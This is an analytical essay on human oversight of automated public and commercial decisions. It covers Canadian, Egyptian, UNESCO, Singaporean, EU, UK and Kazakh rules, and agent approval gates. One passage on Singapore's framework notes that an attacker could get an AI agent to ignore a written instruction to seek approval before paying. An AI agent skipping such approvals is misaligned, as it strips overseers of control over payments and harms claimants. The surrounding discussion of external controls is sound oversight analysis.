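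Autonomy is only a small part of the calculation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one question on whether the department plans full automation, in which the system makes the decision, or partial automation, in which it supports an officer. The question is in a long section on impact, with others about whether the effects are reversible and how long they last.

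Departments publish their results, but scores from different versions of the questionnaire are hard to compare. In two of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, both based on older questionnaires, 30 points put a tool that manages employment insurance work at Level 1, while 27 points put a tool that helps clear a backlog of claims at Level 2.

### When software settles part of a case

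At Canada's immigration department (IRCC), software can settle part of a case, but an officer makes the final decision. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (work permits for foreign graduates) describes tools that identify routine applications and can find an applicant eligible, using criteria that officers developed. An officer then checks whether the applicant is still admissible to Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes the same division of work for visitor visa applications from overseas. Immigration News Canada reported that the department plans a similar tool for study permit extensions and calls it "partial automation".

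The work permit tools can approve eligibility, but any application they do not approve goes to an officer, who may still approve it. This protects applicants from an automatic refusal on eligibility. It protects less against wrong approvals, because the software has already approved eligibility, one of the two main questions, before the officer makes the final decision. The remaining protection depends on whether the officer has the time and authority to reconsider eligibility.

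### Tiers in Egypt and the Ibero-American charter

Egypt's National Council for AI published a guide to its governance framework in March 2026. The OECD's *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, lists the guide as non-binding. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*, there are four tiers:

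- *Red* systems pose an unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights, and the guide prohibits them.
- *Orange* systems are high-risk and include critical infrastructure and biometrics. They must pass a "dual-check", which combines an ethical assessment with a technical audit.
- *Yellow* systems, such as chatbots and software that makes deepfakes, carry limited risk. Their operators must be open about the use of AI and label its output.
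- *Green* systems are standard software tools with minimal risk, subject to a voluntary code of conduct.

At the upper tiers, someone must carry out the checks and attach the labels, but Middle East AI News mentions no tier at which a person must decide individual cases. An orange system could pass both checks and then refuse claims with no caseworker involved. Egypt's demand for a human decision comes from the general sentence in the 2023 charter, whereas Canada ties it to particular levels. The guide could still shape binding rules, because the council intends it to inform a future AI law.

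The *Ibero American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Service* comes from the Latin American Centre for Development Administration (CLAD), an intergovernmental body. Member states apply it voluntarily and in line with their own laws. The charter has three risk tiers, which take into account whether a decision can be reversed.

Its principle of human autonomy applies to public-sector AI in general. Users must keep control over the data and the context in which a system uses it, and must be able to change both. A benefits agency could satisfy this principle by choosing which records its program uses and switching the program off when the law changes, without a person deciding any particular claim. As in Kazakhstan's law, the "user" is probably not the claimant.

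Reversibility has a different weight in each of these schemes. It is one of several additional factors in Singapore's, one scored answer in Canada's and part of the risk tiers in the Ibero-American charter. The summary of Egypt's tiers does not mention it.

### Three steps in one task

All these schemes are easiest to apply to software that produces one outcome per case. An AI agent, usually software built on a language model, plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools such as a database or a payment system. Agents are harder to grade because one task may involve dozens of small decisions with very different consequences.

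Suppose an agent handles the woman's claim from start to finish. It reads her file, then either pays her or sends a letter refusing the claim.

| Step | What could go wrong | Whether staff can undo it | A suitable human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The agent overlooks a record or opens one that it should not see | Usually, though nobody can take back a leak | Out of the loop: the agent reads files for this case without approval, and the system logs each one and blocks the rest |
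| Sending a refusal | The woman gives up her claim or takes out a loan because of a wrong letter | Only partly, since she may already have acted on it | In the loop: a caseworker checks the claim and approves the letter before it goes out |
| Making a payment | The money goes to the wrong account or the amount is wrong | Often, if the right person received it; perhaps not if a stranger did | On the loop: a supervisor has a day to stop routine payments, while large sums and new bank accounts need approval |

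A single grade for the agent would be either too strict or too lax. If a caseworker had to approve every step, the office would spend much of its time giving the agent permission to open files. With no approval required, the agent could send out a refusal without anyone checking it.

Grading the steps separately does not fully solve the problem, because each step depends on earlier ones. If the agent never opens the record from the woman's last employer, it may draft a well-written refusal letter based on incomplete evidence. A caseworker who sees only the letter cannot tell that the record was missed, so the lowest-graded step determines the outcome. A request for approval should therefore list the records the agent used and any it could not find.

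### How Singapore divides work with agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives the most detailed guidance among the documents discussed here on which decisions need a person. It is meant for organisations that deploy agents and builds on the voluntary framework of 2020. Version 1.5 is dated 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June.

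IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, its freedom to choose how to reach a goal. An agent that can only read files may have complete freedom in how it searches them. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure has less autonomy, but it could do more damage if it can change files or make payments.

There are four levels of human involvement, which IMDA adapted from work at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University:

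- *Agent proposes, human operates*: a person reviews and approves every action.
- *Agent and human collaborate*: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves*: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example to delete a database or make a payment above a set amount.
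- *Agent operates, human observes*: the agent needs no approval, although someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The fourth name is a little misleading, because a person who only audits actions afterwards is out of the loop.

An organisation again chooses among such arrangements by considering the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read them, and whether anyone can easily reverse its actions. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled after a mistake, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Likelihood depends partly on autonomy, since an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. The 2020 framework treated the human role as the result of a risk assessment, but here it also affects the risk, so an organisation may have to assess an agent,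 restrict its freedom and then assess it again.

IMDA advises organisations to define the points at which an agent needs human approval. These can include unusual behaviour, final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare and law, and irreversible actions such as sending communications and making payments. A cautious benefit office might therefore require approval for every payment, a stricter rule than the one-day delay in the example above. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

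A written instruction to ask before paying may fail if the agent misinterprets it or an attacker gets the agent to ignore it. IMDA prefers controls outside the model, such as a payment system that releases money only after a caseworker approves. It also suggests that organisations block an action by default when no supervisor is available, which keeps the arrangement at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine waits for approval.

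Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and how practical human review was. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, although the employee who made the request confirms the solution. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, but this seems too generous for password resets and access requests, because an intruder could copy files before an engineer cancelled the access.

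Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, a human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer and the records that the agent can use. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director does not choose each payment, so a wrong salary might still go through if the total stays within the maximum.

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data protection authority has published a note on AI agents and that its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented on them. Kazakhstan's law and Canada's directive have no separate grades for the steps of a task. Under Kazakhstan's definitions, the benefit agent would probably have medium autonomy as a whole, because it makes some decisions itself and people can correct them.

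### Too many requests

Asking people for approval more often does not necessarily give them more control. IMDA warns that constant supervision of agents can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, and that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It gives no measurements of how quickly review gets worse as requests accumulate, so it provides no basis for setting a specific limit on the number of requests.

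Simple arithmetic makes the concern plausible. If an agent handles 200 claims a day and takes ten actions on each, a caseworker who must approve every action gets 2,000 requests. Spending 15 seconds on each would take more than eight hours. If only two actions per claim need approval, the caseworker can spend 75 seconds on each in the same time. Even that is short for a benefit refusal, so the office would probably need more staff or fewer claims per person.

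IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, and a written justification from the reviewer for high-risk actions. It also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rate of changes or very fast responses may be a sign that people are approving machine outputs without really examining them.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tries to reduce how often CodeBuddy, its coding agent, requests approval. The agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users can loosen the settings for low-risk projects, such as internal documentation, and tighten them for projects with access to sensitive data. For complicated commands, the agent adds an explanation in plain language.

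Permanent permission saves time, but a person then approves future actions without seeing them. A developer who allows a command for fetching documentation may later find the agent using a similar one to write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the developer has already allowed that type, but then the software decides which actions a person reviews.

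## What does a requirement of final human determination guarantee?

Singapore and Canada let organisations leave people out of low-risk decisions. Egypt's charter makes no such exception. Its General Guideline 11 states that final human determination is "always in place". The National Council for AI names UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, among the charter's sources. UNESCO had already used the phrase "final human determination", but applied it to far fewer decisions.

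### UNESCO's narrower rule

The phrase "final human determination" comes from paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. The paragraph covers whether to use AI and which method to choose. Final human determination "should apply" where a decision's impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where the decision may involve life and death. The paragraph does not define the phrase.

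The scope of UNESCO's requirement for final human determination grew during drafting. The first version, UNESCO (2020), had a heading on human oversight and determination but reserved no particular kind of decision for people. A consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated that September, the expert group required final human determination only for life-and-death decisions. Global Partners Digital (2021), an organisation that took part in the consultation, reports that the text changed again during two meetings in April and June 2021. The adopted version also covers decisions that are hard to reverse.

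That addition could bring some benefit decisions within the rule. Refusing the woman's claim is unlikely to kill her, but if she loses her flat before an appeal succeeds, paying her the benefit she was owed will not get it back. A spam filter is clearly outside the rule, but the paragraph does not specify how hard a decision must be to reverse, or who judges this.

Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI systems for efficacy, and the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. But an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. Under the same paragraph, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

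UNESCO holds people responsible for every AI system but requires them to make the final determination only in more serious cases. An agency could let a program settle minor claims, but it would still be responsible for the results.

UNESCO is more explicit about the human role in health care. It asks member states to ensure that humans "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though it accepts that AI can assist them. This leaves little doubt that a person must decide for each patient.

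### Two readings of Egypt's rule

Egypt's council dropped UNESCO's limits and added an explanation. Under Guideline 11, humans are ultimately in charge of decisions and can "modify, stop, or retire" the AI system if they think it necessary. The system's owner chooses who has that power.

This wording allows two readings. Under the *case reading*, a person decides every case. Under the *system reading*, a person can change or stop the system, even if no one reviews a particular case.

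The statement that humans are in charge of making decisions supports the case reading. But the powers listed after it all apply to the system, and using them would not settle anyone's claim. Other parts of the charter also favour the system reading. Guideline 4 provides for challenges to an AI system's "prediction, recommendation, or decision", but under the case reading no AI system would make a decision. Guideline 2 mentions automated call centres without criticism, although nobody approves each answer before the caller hears it. The council tags Guideline 11 "Security and Safety", which suits a rule about emergency stops better than one about fair treatment.

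The word "always" makes it even harder to accept the reading that a person must decide each case. Taken literally, that would require someone to approve every message that a spam filter moves. UNESCO could ask for a person in each case because it had limited its requirement to certain kinds of case.

The difference matters most for a program that both decides and implements. Suppose the benefit program refuses the woman's claim overnight and sends the letter. The case reading forbids this, because nobody chose between granting and refusing her claim. The agency could comply by having a caseworker decide each claim, but then the machine would no longer be deciding. The system reading permits the program as it is, as long as someone the owner has chosen can change it or switch it off.

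The table applies both readings to the four combinations of who decides and who implements.

| Arrangement | Case reading | System reading |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker decides and keys in the payment | Complies | Complies if someone can change or stop any AI the office uses |
| A caseworker decides and the system pays | Complies | Complies on the same condition |
| The program decides and a clerk types the letter | Does not comply | Complies on the same condition |
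| The program decides and sends the letter or payment | Does not comply | Complies on the same condition |

Under the system reading, the result is the same in every row, so it cannot show who decides. The reading does not even require that someone can reverse a particular decision. A program with high autonomy under Kazakhstan's law would satisfy the system reading if its owner could switch it off.

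The system reading does rule out some arrangements. For example, a ministry might rent a program that only a foreign supplier can alter or shut down. If the ministry counts as the owner, it breaks the guideline because nobody it appoints could stop the program, whereas the supplier, as owner, could comply by appointing its own engineers. The charter does not specify which of them counts as the owner.

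UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire for teams that develop or buy AI systems, avoids the ambiguity by asking separately whether a decision that affects people gets meaningful human oversight "before it takes effect" and whether a person can override the system's decisions and, if so, who has the authority. An agency could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The public would learn much more from those answers than from a statement that final human determination is in place.

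### What people want from a human decision

People who call for a human decision usually want one or more of four things: someone answerable for the outcome, a chance to correct errors, a route of appeal, and respect for the person affected. Neither reading of the requirement provides all four.

Who is answerable does not depend on which reading is correct, because Guideline 10 requires that ultimate responsibility for an AI system's behaviour and outcomes always lie with "natural or legal persons", meaning human beings or bodies such as companies. The wording closely follows paragraph 68 of UNESCO's recommendation. Under this principle, an agency is responsible for wrongly refusing a claim even if none of its staff saw it.

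Under the case reading, there is also an individual who made the decision, but that may be the wrong person to blame. A caseworker with three minutes per file may have had no way to find the program's mistake. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tie responsibility to control. Their account, as *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains, has two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the process must be the person's own. If the caseworker would have approved the refusal even with a letter on file proving the woman's case, the process fails the first condition.

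The two readings help correct different kinds of error. A caseworker who examines the woman's claim may notice a mistake in her records that someone in charge of the whole program would probably never see. But the caseworker may miss a fault that affects a few claims in every hundred, since each wrong refusal looks like an ordinary one. Someone who monitors all the results and can change the program is more likely to find that fault.

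Finding the fault does not help the people it has already affected. Suppose the program wrongly refuses ten claims a night and a manager stops it after five nights. This prevents further errors but leaves 50 people wrongly refused. Guideline 11 gives the manager power over the system but does not mention reopening those claims.

Neither reading gives a right of appeal. A caseworker's decision can be final, and a claimant cannot make the owner's appointee use the power to stop the program. Guideline 4 fills part of this gap by calling for mechanisms that let anyone adversely affected by an AI system challenge its outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. But it does not set a deadline, give anyone the power to change the result, or require a person to hear the challenge, so an agency could have a second program review the first one's refusals. UNESCO goes further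 in paragraph 38, which says people should be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can "review and correct the decision".

The strongest argument for the case reading is respect for the person affected. Someone who loses an income may want another person to consider her circumstances, even if the decision stays the same. UNESCO's assessment guide lists reducing the "dehumanising effects" of automated decisions as one purpose of human oversight. The system reading does not serve this purpose, because an engineer can have the power to retire a program without knowing that the person affected exists.

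Even so, a human decision does not always show more respect than an automated one. A caseworker who approves a refusal without opening the file gives the woman no more consideration than she would get from the program alone. She might prefer a program that pays her correctly the same day to a considerate official who takes six weeks. Respect may depend more on whether someone will listen when she objects than on who made the decision.

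### What Guideline 11 leaves open

The guideline identifies a power and who assigns it, but several practical matters remain open on either reading:

- *Competence.* The people with the power need no particular training or knowledge of the field. Other parts of the charter call for domain experts on development teams, but those experts need not be the people who can stop the system.
- *Time.* There is no minimum time for examining a case and no limit on how long it may take to stop a faulty system.
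- *Information.* Guideline 4 promises plain information to people who challenge an outcome. Guideline 11 makes no similar promise to the people with power over the system, who may not know that anything is wrong.
- *Records.* Nobody has to record who intervened, when or why, or who saw a warning and did nothing.
- *Independence.* The owner could appoint a manager whose bonus depends on how many claims the program handles. UNESCO's assessment guide asks project teams to consider the biases that may come with the power to override.
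- *Grounds for acting.* The appointees may act if they consider it necessary, but no error rate or number of complaints obliges them to.

Some of these gaps concern whether the power would work at all. Liu and Xu review research on "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They conclude that authority to operate a system is not enough. People must also understand how it makes decisions and be able to intervene effectively, and it must be possible to trace responsibility to them. Guideline 11 partly covers effective intervention. Guideline 10 states a principle for tracing responsibility but provides for no records to support it. Legal tests of whether a person's involvement was real cover some of the same conditions.

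### Jordan and the Arab League

Two other charters in the region show that a general document can be more specific. *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, from Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship, relies on conscience and commitment "without coercion". In the Arabic text, nobody should have to submit to an AI system's decisions without a right to human intervention. The English version is garbled and appears to grant the right to the AI.

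Jordan's rule would permit the program that refuses claims overnight, as long as the woman could have a person intervene. She could therefore start a human review herself, whereas Egypt's Guideline 11 gives control of the system to people the owner chooses. Jordan's code also calls for an easy way to complain, a response without delay, system records and audit files. It holds the natural persons involved accountable for damage, while Egypt also allows a legal person, such as a company, to be held accountable. But Jordan's code does not specify whether the person who intervenes must be able to reverse the decision.

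The Arab League's *الميثاق العربي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025), or Arab Charter on the Ethics of AI, comes closer to the case reading, though it is guidance and does not replace national laws. Under the charter, AI should not replace human decisions in strategic, top-priority fields that affect people's dignity and rights. In those fields, AI offers options, and specialists and decision-makers make the final decision. A separate principle calls for mandatory human oversight of pivotal, high-impact decisions.

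If unemployment benefit counts as one of those fields, the overnight program would not comply with the Arab League's charter. The charter also calls for traceable decisions, human review and a right to challenge. Like UNESCO, the Arab League can require more of the person who decides because its strictest requirements apply to the most serious decisions. But it also has a broad statement that the final decision should stay with humans, which is as ambiguous as Egypt's.

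### Is general wording a mistake?

Egypt's council had reasons to keep Guideline 11 general. The charter was a first attempt that the council expected to review every year, and it covers everything from call centres to hospitals. A minimum review time that suits a benefit claim would make no sense for a spam filter. Under Guideline 8, regulators in each field introduce certification or similar rules based on that field's requirements. These rules could set the reviewer competence and review time that Guideline 11 omits.

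Vague terms can also help people reach agreement. The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks. According to Liu and Xu, it still has no universally accepted definition, but it has given supporters and critics of autonomous technology some common ground. A precise definition might have ended the talks early. Similarly, a ministry that would reject a rule about caseworkers may accept that people should make the final decision, and citizens can then ask what this means in practice.

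But the same vagueness makes compliance easy to claim. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised meaningful human control as too subjective and ambiguous to put into practice. Guideline 11 has a similar problem, since an owner can satisfy the system reading by naming someone who can switch off the software. Claimants who hear that final human determination is always in place may reasonably think that a person decided their case, but the charter also allows the owner to mean only that someone could have stopped the program.

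The objection to Guideline 11 is stronger than a general complaint about vague principles, because the council could have removed the main ambiguity without writing detailed rules for every field. It could have required each system's owner to state whether a person settles every case, reviews cases on request or only controls the system. A call centre and a hospital could give different answers, and the people affected would know which kind of human determination they were getting.

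## When does the law treat a person as the one who decided?

Egypt's charter leaves open whether a person must decide each case. Courts and regulators have to address that question when someone complains that software refused her a loan or a job and the company replies that an employee made the decision.

The line between recommending and deciding is the hardest to draw because ordinary records rarely show it. A log can show whether a program sent a payment and whether a supervisor had a day to stop it. It can also show that a caseworker pressed "refuse", but not whether they would have pressed "grant" if the file had supported the claim. Suppose a program recommends refusing 100 claims and the caseworker refuses 97 of them. With the same software and the same signature, the caseworker may have read every file and found three mistakes, or opened only three files and accepted the other 97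 recommendations unread.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and public bodies across the European Union. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. Article 22 could therefore cover the woman's unemployment claim.

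The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

According to Rijo, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful for a decision to fall outside Article 22. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the article by adding an employee who signs whatever score the software produces.

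The law is easiest to apply when no person is involved. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground for the fine as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In a news report on Euronext's site, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. The dispute is about whether anyone reviewed those cases, so it reveals little about how much review is enough.

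### The SCHUFA judgment

A harder case came to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) from Germany. SCHUFA is a private company that scores how likely consumers are to repay a loan, by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

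In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the answer was yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reached this answer by taking the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble applies it to measures that significantly affect someone. The court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
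- *The decision must be solely automated.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
- *The effect must be legal or similarly significant.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though a bank issued the refusal.

The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might have owed her one, but lenders generally do not have the information needed to provide it.

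The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether a German law on scoring provided one, and held that any such law must include the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. Rijo reports that in 2025 the court also limited the kind of secrecy OQ had met. An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must submit any trade secrecy claim to the authority or court.

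The court asked whether software alone had produced the score, not how carefully bank staff read applications, so someone at the bank could still have made a decision. Staff who studied every file and found the score reliable might refuse as many people with low scores as staff who read none of the files.

The ruling is awkward for companies that sell scores because they may not know whether a score counts as a decision. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, but only information when it goes to a landlord who also interviews applicants. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the score counted as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding. The CJEU set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, so another court with weaker evidence about lenders could reach a different result.

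The reasoning could also apply to the benefit office. If a contractor supplied fraud scores and caseworkers refused nearly every claim with a high score, the contractor would probably have made an automated decision about the woman. She could then ask the contractor to explain the decision, even though a caseworker had signed the refusal.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has replaced its Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

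The UK restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. An organisation there may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies in the UK may have less reason to pretend that a person decides, because a nominal reviewer usually helps them avoid only these safeguards, whereas in the EU one can help them avoid a ban.

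The regulator's detailed advice is still a draft. The Information Commissioner's Office published the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The new Information Commission took over the office's functions in September, and in November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a study of automated recruitment, a person must be able to really influence a decision before it is applied, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft guidance says reviewers should also be trained to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Helping to design the system does not count, because designers work before any candidate applies.

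The ICO found evidence that most employers in the study were making solely automated decisions in practice. These employers had said that their software only supported decisions, since managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. These rejections are solely automated even though the manager clicks to reject each candidate.

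A single hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions. The manager decides about the green candidates, whose answers they weigh, while the software in effect decides about the red ones. A benefit office would have the same problem if caseworkers read the files of claimants they expected to pay but only skimmed the proposed refusals.

The case study leaves open how much attention is enough. A manager hiring a lorry driver may need only five seconds to see that an applicant has no licence, and could reasonably call the rejection considered. The same manager would need longer to judge whether a low score for "adaptability" was fair. The time spent on a review is better evidence when a court knows what the reviewer had to check.

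The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision is therefore not entirely automated if an officer could have objected, even if the officer never looked at it. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on when human involvement counts as meaningful under the general test. They could use them to exclude quick approvals, or to accept a kind of review that a court would have found inadequate.

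### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns whether people can oversee a high-risk system, regardless of whether a person or the system makes the individual decisions. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

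- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

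Generally, none of this requires a person to approve each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must usually separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

A program that refuses benefit claims overnight could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act if staff understood its output and could reverse its refusals or shut it down. The refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR because the staff overseeing the program had not decided the claims, so the agency would need a law authorising automated refusals or another exception.

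The requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that they will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

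### Does a click make a feed low-autonomy?

Kazakhstan's low-autonomy grade requires a person to make the final choice and act on it, which has led to a dispute about online shops and news sites. In an article published by Chambers, lawyers write that these platforms may argue that their recommendation feeds qualify, because the software only suggests products or stories and the user chooses what to click or buy.

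The lawyers call this a fundamental legal error. In their view, the human in the loop on whom the law relies is an operator associated with the system's owner, not a shopper. A feed appears within milliseconds, so no employee can approve it first. The software therefore decides what to show, and the system is not low-autonomy.

Article 17(2) of Kazakhstan's law does not fully support either side. Its definition of low autonomy uses the ordinary word for a human being, not the law's defined term "user", which weakens any claim that the choice must be the user's. But the law refers to owners and possessors of systems throughout, and this definition does not mention an owner or operator either, so the lawyers have added a condition that is not in the text.

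Under their reading, the low grade would also cover little outside the workplace. A navigation app suggests a route, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. No employee of the app's owner checks the suggestion. If only an operator's choice counted, the app would have at least medium autonomy, even though the low grade expressly covers systems that produce recommendations and options.

The platforms' argument has a different weakness. The software selects which products to display, as the recommendation engine in the OECD's survey does. Shoppers can reject everything on the screen, but they cannot choose a product that the software has left out. If a small seller's goods never appear, the software has decided the outcome for that seller.

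The European and British tests help separate these choices. Under the UK test, a shopper's click would not count as human involvement in deciding what to display, because it comes after the display. The SCHUFA reasoning supports the platforms on purchases, because banks almost always followed a low score, whereas shoppers ignore most of what a feed shows them. But neither test would usually restrict the feed. Rijo notes that Article 22 does not cover most advertising delivery, and choosing which shoes to display rarely has a significant effect on the shopper.

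The low grade also does not exempt platforms from Kazakhstan's prohibitions. Article 17(3) does not mention autonomy. It bans systems with certain capabilities, including manipulative methods that distort people's behaviour and limit their ability to make informed decisions, so a feed that does this is illegal at any grade. The Chambers article describes the bans as aimed mainly at high-autonomy systems, but apparently as part of the platforms' reasoning.

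Another ban could be a more immediate concern for platforms. It prohibits assessing and classifying people over time by their social behaviour or their known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics, unless another law allows it. Read literally, this could cover a feed that sorts shoppers by predicted income or interests. A court might limit the ban to more serious forms of social scoring, but a low-autonomy grade would not help the platform either way.

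The dispute over the grade therefore has few legal consequences at present. Staff can normally remove a product from a feed or change how the software ranks it, so a feed that was not low-autonomy would probably be medium-autonomy, and neither grade carries duties of its own. Two other provisions, which apply regardless of the grade, matter more to the people affected. Article 7(2) gives users the right to know about automated processing when AI is used to make decisions about them, and to learn how they can object. Article 21(4) leaves the requirements for solely automated decisions to Kazakhstan's personal data law.

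### Where the tests agree and disagree

Authority is the most widely supported factor. The clerk who can only type up a program's refusals lacks it, and so would not count as the decision-maker under the EU or UK rules. The UK draft and the AI Act also require competence.

The law is less settled on what information a person needs to count as the one who decided. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a recruiter considers candidates' answers and CVs as well as their scores. In SCHUFA, the bank generally would not know how the score was produced. The CJEU treated this as a problem for OQ's right to an explanation and did not ask whether it also prevented bank staff from making a real decision.

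None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, although a heavy caseload can be evidence that nobody really reviewed one. The laws differ most on actual influence. The table applies four of the tests to the benefit office, assuming each covers it. It leaves out Article 14 because that article does not determine who decided.

| Arrangement | EU Article 22 | UK general test | UK intelligence-services test | Kazakhstan's grade |
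|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reads every file but refuses nearly every claim that a contractor scores as risky | The contractor's score is probably an automated decision | Probably a human decision | Not entirely automated | Low |
| A caseworker could grant claims but approves the program's refusals unread | Solely automated | Solely automated | Not entirely automated | Low |
| The program refuses claims unless a supervisor objects within a day, and no supervisor ever looks | Solely automated | Solely automated | Not entirely automated | Medium |
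| The program refuses claims overnight and staff can reverse the refusals later | Solely automated | Solely automated | Entirely automated | Medium |

The difference between the second and third rows separates tests that depend on what people do from tests that an unused power can satisfy. An agency could move from the fourth row to the third by delaying its letters for a day, which would change the result under the intelligence-services test even if no one read a file during the delay.

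In the first row, the EU and UK tests give different results even though the caseworker is conscientious. The SCHUFA test depends on how the score affects results across many cases, while the UK test depends on what the reviewer did in this one. The woman could ask the contractor for an explanation under the EU test. Under the UK test, she would probably lose the special safeguards for automated decisions because a person had considered her claim, even if that person could not tell her why the program had scored her as risky.

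## Do people with the final say change what the machine recommends?

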